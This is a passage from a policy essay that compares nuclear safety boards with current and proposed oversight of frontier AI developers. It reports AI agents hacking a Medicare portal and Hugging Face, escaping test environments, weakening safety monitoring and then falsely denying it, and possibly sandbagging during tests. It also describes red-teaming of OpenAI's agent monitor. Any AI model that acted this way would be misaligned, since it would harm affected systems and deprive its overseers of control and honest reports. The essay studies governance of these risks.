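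But a fear of helping competitors doesn't explain withholding the evidence from a public body sworn to secrecy. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, writing that the missing information was too sensitive to give to the committee (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026). In 1956 the AEC had at least offered Congress the Fermi letter in confidence.

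A Commons committee can formally demand papers but has little means of enforcing the demand on a company based in California. Congress has stronger subpoena power, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, has urged Congress to use it to get the full report.

METR's access was most useful for checking what Anthropic had already told the public. In August the company published a report on the risks of its models, which stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which was less definite, the company's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

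Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, so a small difference in the estimate of that acceleration could matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

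On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic had no duty to respond to METR. The review may have influenced its decision, but the company was about to sell shares to the public and had its own legal reasons to be careful.

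The episode resembles the dispute over the 23 rem estimate at Los Alamos. In both cases, an organization had set its own limit and published or approved a figure just on the side of it that suited the organization, and outsiders who could see the underlying work found reasons to doubt the figure. The board could publish its corrections in detail, but METR had to ask readers to trust its judgment.

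### Can an invited reviewer be independent?

METR's record suggests that an outside reviewer can, to some extent, criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR far more access a few months later.

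METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also warned readers that it could lose access if it criticized redactions. A reviewer whose access depends on a company's goodwill may soften its criticism without being asked.

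Anthropic has since widened the arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), posted on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, puts the team at six people, with company computers, desks and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's risk analysis. That protects the team's conclusions, but the November report shows that little evidence can remain when a company controls the details, even if it doesn't control the conclusion.

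Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, which helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic for much of its income, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms. The defense board's statute would bar a member with a significant financial tie to a DOE contractor.

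Other developers have also given METR access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. The terms let a company withdraw without METR announcing it, so the list of participants would not show whether any had. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, as a resident inspector could have done.

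On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

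In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that there are not yet settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims an auditor could prove wrong. She thinks good standards will require many researchers to debate shared evidence. The AEC was in a similar position with reactors in the 1950s. If Cotra is right, redactions do more harm now than they would in a mature field, because they hide evidence needed to write the standards.

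### Europe's scientific panel and the Commission

The European Union is the main place where a regulator can require frontier AI developers to answer questions about their models. Its AI Act of 2024 also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel is more like the reactor committee than the defense board, because it advises a regulator with direct authority.

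The Commission selects up to 60 panel members for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert," its most formal tool, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to come under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons.

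Panel members have no right of their own to enter a company or read its files. They can ask the Commission to request information for them, and it may do so if the request is necessary and proportionate. Congress avoided this extra approval step for the defense board by letting the board judge what information it needed.

The Act binds the panel to confidentiality and does not require its alerts to be published. The Commission "may" use its powers in response to an alert, but it does not have to explain publicly why it declined to do so. Good advice could therefore stay in a regulator's files, as it did with the Fermi letter. The experts' independence would be more useful if the Act required the Commission to publish each alert and its response, with trade secrets removed.

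The Commission itself has much stronger powers, most of which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it.

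A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once revenue passes €500 million, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission may soon test these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had earlier reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. This could be a serious gap. The exemption makes sense for a university experiment, but METR found that companies may use their most capable models internally for some time before the public hears of them, and some never go on sale.

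### The government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Ministers decide its budget and mission. It has more technical staff than most regulators could hire, but it has no legal right to access models. Developers give it access because they want its help, value its approval or hope to avoid regulation.

Developers have so far kept giving AISI their models to test. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of December 3, a foreign office minister wrote that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before their release. The answer describes strong relationships with developers but mentions no duty to cooperate. A developer could withhold its next model without breaking a law, and AISI could do little except object.

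AISI publishes many of its test results, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and has to protect their confidential information. It can recommend a change before release, but the developer does not have to reply or delay the release.

Members of Parliament have asked whether this is enough. In a letter of September 4 to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration," a statement that did not commit him to any of them.

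The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements, also voluntary, that let it test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before and after release. The center doesn't need permission to examine a model if the developer has put the weights online, and in 2025 it examined DeepSeek's Chinese models this way. But it can't tell from the weights how a company trained the model, what went wrong in testing, or what the company is using internally.

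One federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can compel AI companies to answer questions. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded on October 26 that Anthropic executives testify. It had already subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel testimony about whether a company misled its customers. That is a much narrower subject than whether its models are safe, since a company could describe a dangerous model honestly and give the FTC little to act on.

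### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of the company's directors, can stop the release of a model, a power that neither nuclear body ever had. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied.

The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized and had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the terms OpenAI accepted, the committee is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safety measures, including a halt. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. He could still attend the company board's meetings and see the company's information.

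OpenAI's board chooses the members of the company's safety committee, and some of them are allowed to be directors of the company whose product they are judging. The committee doesn't have to publish its findings or disclose that it considered stopping a model and decided against it. When it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is satisfied, badly informed or unwilling to delay a valuable product.

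The committee may still catch problems, and it can act on them faster than any outsider. But like DOE's own safety experts at headquarters, it can also miss problems, and an outside reviewer is needed most when it does.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish certain documents and holds them to what they published, but it does not create a panel of reviewers.

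The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessment and describes how far outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

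Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as possible, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a leading developer, although it could lose much more money if a court found that it had broken its own safety promises and customers left.

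Some information goes only to the state. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. The law that requires these reports also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may be the state's best chance of learning what a company has left out.

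New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has publication rules similar to California's and a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and assigns oversight to a new office within the state's financial regulator. That office could review company documents with more knowledge than California's reviewers have now. Neither state has inspectors like the defense board's, who can enter a building and find safety problems such as sprinklers that are turned off.

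### Incidents that companies chose to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to a November report in *Information Age*, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

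The breach was one of many. *Fortune* reported that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied it. In July, a group of OpenAI agents had got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorized message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

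OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing so much. A company that looks harder for misbehavior and reports it honestly will seem worse than one that does neither, so the number of incidents disclosed is a poor basis for ranking developers. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report* about Anthropic's August report, which included alarming facts the company did not have to reveal.

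But the same company decided which cases to look for, when to publish them and how much detail to give. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Both companies replied, but Representative Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the request, complained that neither had supplied all the information the members wanted (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). A letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

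METR has also published a short investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face hack. An outside account is valuable because OpenAI had a stake in how people understood the incident. METR could investigate because OpenAI allowed it to, and nobody had the right to investigate the Medicare case.

California's new law probably would not have brought the Medicare breach to light sooner. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to meeting that definition than the one that entered the Medicare portal.

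Europe's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It is unclear whether a minor breach in Australia would have to be reported, and the report would go to the AI Office, not the Australian government. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in California and Europe without informing the victim's government.

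The reporting rules all apply only after a company knows of an incident, and outsiders usually can't learn of one unless the company reports it. This weakness matters more than the rules' definitions. Weapons plants also report their own accidents, but the board's resident inspectors keep their own count, as they did with the glovebox fires at Los Alamos.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving outside evaluators a right to examine frontier models. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

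One of the more demanding proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it asked for, and those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department has the computers and weapons scientists to do the testing. It does not run the AI companies, so it would avoid the conflict of interest it has in overseeing its own plants, although its laboratories work closely with several of the companies.

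Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito took a milder approach in the VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, which would have the government write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. The guidelines could help with the lack of standards that worries Cotra, but a developer could still refuse to give evaluators access.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license. Critics have reason to worry, since a developer could choose a lenient one. Licensing would have its own problems in such a young field, because few groups are qualified and officials might write today's immature methods into the rules. A ban on financial ties between developers and evaluators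 would answer the critics' concern without requiring anyone to define a correct evaluation.

The draft's limit on government action is harder to defend. Officials could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would fall on the government, even though the company would hold most of the evidence, whereas a company that wants to run a reactor has to show the NRC that the reactor is safe. Requiring the risk to be imminent makes the government's task harder still, since the best time to act on a design flaw is long before an accident is close.

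The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic responded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. California and New York have the only American laws that require frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks, and a broad override could remove them before a federal evaluator had begun work. In her December 4 letter, White wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed five principles for safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The company now supports, in general terms, stricter rules than those in the bill it circulated in October, but it may find specific clauses harder to support.

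### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | What they have a right to see | What they may publish | What the developer must do in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR, which picks its own team | Nothing by law; Anthropic can decline requests | Its conclusions, and the fact that Anthropic made redactions; Anthropic can remove non-public evidence | Nothing |
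| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Nothing directly; it can ask the Commission to request information | The AI Act contains no duty to publish alerts, and members must protect confidential information | Nothing to the panel; the Commission may act on an alert |
| European Commission | It is the regulator, and can appoint outside experts | Documents, models and source code, under the Act's conditions | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Comply, or face fines and market restrictions |
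| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Nothing by law; developers give access voluntarily | Test results, without developers' confidential information | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Department of Commerce | Nothing by law, apart from models anyone can download | Test results, within the terms of its agreements | Nothing |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's board | Internal safety information about major releases | No separate right or duty to publish | Obey, including an order to halt a release |
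| California's disclosure law | No review panel; state officials receive reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | A yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's disclosure law, from January 2027 | State officials in a new office | Incident reports within 72 hours, and the documents the law requires | Reports by the new office | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

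## Which features would carry over to an AI safety body?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board that could stop an AI developer from using a new model, a power that no outside reviewer in the United States now has. The proposal assumes that the federal government has taken over developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work, and runs it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this and considers only how to make such a project safer.

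Like the defense nuclear safety board, the AI safety body would be made up of technical experts appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. Members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors working on site.

The new board would have much more power than the nuclear one. Congress would authorize it to approve or refuse the project's next step at several checkpoints: before the main training run, before the later training that refines the model, before anyone uses the model internally, and whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which a supermajority of the board would have to accept.

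Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the supermajority. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so two unconvinced members could stop a training run. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a change to the reporting rules.

### Advice or a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that advice can take too long to have an effect. DOE considered better ventilation for the Los Alamos plutonium building for 12 years before dropping it, and the fire sprinklers for the tritium plants at Savannah River are due in 2037. No severe earthquake has struck either site in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of an AI system more capable than people would be irreversible. If so, an adviser who failed to persuade the project in time would not get another chance.

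A veto would also discourage obstruction. DOE can withhold a document from the defense board and keep its plants running, but a project that withheld evidence from a board with a veto would not get approval. Empty seats on the defense board mostly help the department it reviews. If a board with a veto had too few members to vote, it could not approve anything, so the President would have a reason to fill the seats, though he might instead ask Congress to abolish the board.

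The case for making the body advisory is partly political. A government racing China to build AGI would raise the same military objection to a veto that Congress accepted in 1988. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to answer this objection by limiting the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to other officials, but acknowledges that the two overlap. A board member who believed that a rival was three months behind might accept a weaker safety case. An advisory body can describe the danger and let an elected official weigh it against the risk of the rival getting ahead.

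A veto can also make reviewers more cautious about objecting. Members whose refusal would idle billions of dollars' worth of computers will face heavy pressure to approve, and once they have approved a model, they have a reason to defend it. An adviser can raise a small doubt with much less at stake.

The hardest problem for a veto is deciding what counts as safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. The pause could last indefinitely if the board could not say what evidence would end it. Whether people accept that risk, and therefore a veto, will depend largely on how likely they think the next model is to escape human control.

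An advisory body can start work before anyone has set numerical safety goals. The reactor safeguards committee reviewed plants for more than 20 years before it helped the NRC write such goals.

### How well does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the first years of the atomic age, military strategy, or treaties and international agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation by agencies such as the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, and several works in this group call for developers to show that their risks fall below limits set in advance.

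Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. They also argue that software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy don't need the two fields to be closely alike. Nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This is a good defense of studying the history, but it offers less support for copying an institution, since Hatz acknowledges that copying a policy directly requires much closer similarity.

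However, several objections are weaker against a domestic safety board than against a treaty. Hidden software is a serious problem for an inspector searching for a secret project abroad, but much less so for one who has a right to enter a known company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with civilian nuclear power for a similar reason. It focuses on accidents at a company's plant, so governments' central control of nuclear weapons matters less to the comparison.

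A country can have a review body and still ignore its most important problem. Japan had formal safety procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but according to research cited in the same account, these procedures allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

Inspections are also harder for AI because a model, unlike a reactor, might change its behavior when it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can tell tests from real use, and warns that they might deliberately underperform or hide their aims. A reviewer who tests only the finished model could be misled, so they also need records of how the company trained it and how it has behaved in ordinary use.

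The nuclear record is limited as evidence. The reactor committee and the defense board come from one country and one industry, and each had several features working at once, so nobody can say precisely how much any one feature contributed.

### Letting the reviewer decide what to see

The defense board's right to decide what information it needed worked for about three decades because DOE cooperated. When DOE began refusing requests in 2026, the board had no easy way to take another federal department to court.

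A private AI developer would be easier to compel than a federal agency. Federal agencies routinely ask judges to enforce subpoenas against companies, and such a case would not put two parts of the executive branch on opposite sides. Private ownership would therefore help here, although critics treat it as a weakness in the nuclear comparison. A company could still argue that a request fell outside the board's mission. Congress could narrow that argument by defining the mission as preventing catastrophic harm and giving the board access to any relevant information held anywhere in the company.

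Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI oversight than for reactor oversight. NRC reviewers already read reactor companies' confidential designs, but a rival would need years to build a plant from them. A new AI training method might fit in a paragraph that a reviewer could remember. An AI board would need penalties for leaks and a waiting period before former staff could work for a competitor of a company they had reviewed.

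An AI safety body should also avoid keeping its own copies of companies' sensitive documents, because thieves would then have another target. Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a practical solution, in which reviewers read the documents on the company's own computers and don't take copies away.

### Binding reports

A reporting requirement works if the recipient expects consequences for ignoring it. DOE usually answered the defense board's requirements until 2026, when it missed five new ones and faced no penalty. Congress could easily fix this problem for AI companies by adding a daily fine. Fines work better on a company than on a government department, which would pay them with public money.

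The defense board often asks for yearly reports, which suits a building that changes slowly, but the timing needs more thought for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability or the project's "effective compute" rises by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently the developer uses it.

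The size of that set amount greatly affects how often developers must test. In 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. If effective compute grew by a factor of 16, OpenAI's rule would trigger four rounds of tests, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one.

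A company could try to stay just under a threshold or describe a capability in a way that kept it off the list. The quarterly report limits how long the company could hide a problem in either way, and an on-site inspector could check the figures.

### Inspectors on site

At the weapons plants, an inspector can often see a hazard by walking around, such as missing ceiling tiles that have disabled the sprinklers. The equivalent in an AI company might be a monitoring program that an employee or an AI agent has turned off, which nobody would notice by walking around. An inspector would need to read activity logs and lists of permissions, and have enough technical skill to understand them.

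METR's team at Anthropic already does something close to this, and Anthropic compares it to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

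METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was accelerating, when a weaker reviewer might have kept quiet. Gyges therefore goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, but is right that revocable access is a problem. Government inspectors with a legal right to stay would solve it. They could still become too friendly with the staff, so the board should rotate them between companies.

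Inspectors could also look for training runs that a developer had not declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared job, and the auditor would learn nothing about the job's contents. Belfield expected only five to ten companies in the world to matter for this kind of oversight, few enough for a resident program to cover. But the number will stay that small only if leading models continue to need enormous data centers. If better methods let smaller companies build dangerous models cheaply, inspectors would have far more places to cover.

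### Finding members

Congress could require the defense board's members to be "respected experts" because nuclear safety was an established profession by 1988. The Navy and the civilian power industry had trained many people who did not work for weapons contractors. AI has no comparable supply of independent experts in catastrophic risk.

Academic reputation is a poor substitute for knowledge of catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the field. The obvious places to look for members are METR, Redwood Research, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and defense agencies that test complex systems. Several of these organizations have worked closely with AI developers.

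Choosing among the candidates would be contentious. In the same survey, experts who knew more about catastrophic risks were more worried about them. A board of specialists in those risks might therefore lean toward caution, and critics would call it stacked. A board drawn from AI researchers in general might include people who had never studied them. Appointing some of both groups would help, and members could attach signed dissents to the board's advice, as members of the reactor committee do.

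*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a workable compromise on conflicts of interest, which would draw on industry insiders' knowledge without letting them control the result. The main committee would exclude anyone currently employed by industry or government, or paid significant sums as a consultant, but would accept former employees. Working groups of 15 to 20 experts would do the detailed studies, and up to three members of each could have industry ties.

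An American board could use the same arrangement for its staff and consultants. Its members should have no financial interest in a developer, just as the defense board's statute bars its members from having one in a DOE contractor. In proposals from some of the studies in Hatz's review, private firms would do routine audits of security and management under public supervision, leaving the government's scarce experts to concentrate on the most dangerous models.

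### Publishing without helping attackers or rivals

The nuclear bodies could publish a great deal because most of what they found was safe to reveal. A report on an untested sprinkler is little help to someone designing a bomb. In AI, evidence that a model is dangerous may also help people misuse it or build a better one. Anthropic gives both reasons for keeping some of its safety information private.

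Security flaws and trade secrets call for different disclosure rules. If reviewers discover a way to get past a company's monitoring, the board could tell the company first and publish later, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. A deadline would prevent the company from delaying publication forever. Trade secrets may stay valuable for longer, so the board could publish its conclusion and send the full evidence to a congressional committee in confidence.

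Who decides what to remove matters even more. METR has better terms for its team inside Anthropic than it had for its November report. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can demand deletions only in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a deletion justified.

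METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage users or developers, and commented on what the company had removed from the public version. A statutory board should go further and make the deletions itself, while allowing the company to appeal to a judge. Otherwise the company could remove the evidence readers need to check the board's conclusion.

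### A required written reply

A Secretary of Energy who rejects a recommendation must give reasons that Congress and the public can examine. The chief executive of an AI company does not answer to Congress in the same way. But a false or misleading published reply could create legal risks for the company, because the FTC can act against a business that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements.

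As a result, lawyers would probably make the replies vague. The board could ask narrow questions, such as which control the company would add, when that control would take effect, and how anyone could check it. A firm date is especially important because DOE often accepted recommendations and then let the work fall behind.

A duty to reply is probably the easiest of the nuclear features to copy, since it needs neither a licensing agency nor agreed technical standards. When METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026, Anthropic had no obligation to defend the survey or replace it. A required reply would have let readers compare both sides' reasoning.

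### Review before a license

The reactor safeguards committee owes much of its influence to the fact that its review is part of getting a license that companies need. No American AI developer needs a license to train or use a model, so Congress would have to create a license or similar requirement that included the AI safety body's review.

Belfield suggests introducing oversight in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for approval. Regulators might later also decide whether models can be released to the public. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to assemble large numbers of advanced chips.

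Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with an incentive for developers. They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The same law made the reactor committee's review compulsory, so Congress has combined limited liability with compulsory safety review before. But limiting liability can leave victims without full compensation and gives companies less reason to be careful.

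The NRC also has a numerical standard for judging applications. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that designers must show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for an AI model yet. Until someone can, a reviewer could hold a developer to the limits in its own safety policy, as the defense board did with DOE's 25 rem guideline. But the developer could loosen those limits, so the law should at least require it to announce and explain any change.

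### An objection on the defense board's timetable

Suppose an AI safety board has all the defense board's powers and follows its timetable. A company is using an unreleased model to write and run code for its next model. The board finds that the unreleased model can change the software that monitors it. On January 4, 2027, the board sends the company's chief executive a draft recommendation to remove that permission and add an independent monitor. The company accepts the recommendation but uses all the time allowed.

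As in the nuclear case, the full process takes 530 days. For comparison, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR update from November, estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

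The number of doublings is 530 ÷ 110, or about 4.8. That would multiply the time horizon by 2^4.8, or about 28.

| Day | Date | Step | Time horizon compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 4, 2027 | The board sends its draft | 1 |
| 30 | February 3, 2027 | The board publishes the final version | 1.2 times |
| 75 | March 20, 2027 | The company accepts | 1.6 times |
| 165 | June 18, 2027 | The company sends its plan | 2.8 times |
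| 530 | June 17, 2028 | The company finishes the work | About 28 times |

The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that involve up to 27 hours of work. If the trend continued, that length would reach about 760 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work, by June 2028.

This does not mean that the model would be 28 times as dangerous, or even 28 times as useful. METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR (2026) has warned that time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

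The doublings also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems fairly robust for these tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change either way would give between 4.4 and 5.4 doublings in 530 days.

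It is much less clear that work inside the companies is changing as quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, the model's ability to do real research might grow by far less than a factor of 28 during the board's process.

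The timetable would still be too slow, because the company would probably replace the model long before the end. METR reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026, and Anthropic had published its technical report on Opus 5.5 by late September. The Los Alamos plutonium building, by contrast, was still in use 17 years after the board's 2009 recommendation. An AI board should make recommendations about a company's practices, such as who may change its monitoring software, so that the recommendations also apply to the next model.

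A refusal would be faster. If the company rejected the recommendation on day 75 and the board reaffirmed it at once, the company would have to give its final answer by day 105. The public would know both sides' positions in less than one doubling. But the company could use the model throughout, with the permission that worried the board still in place.

### Would the emergency route help?

Under the defense board's emergency procedure, an AI board would send its objection straight to the President. The procedure covers severe threats as well as imminent ones, so the AI board would not have to prove that a disaster was close.

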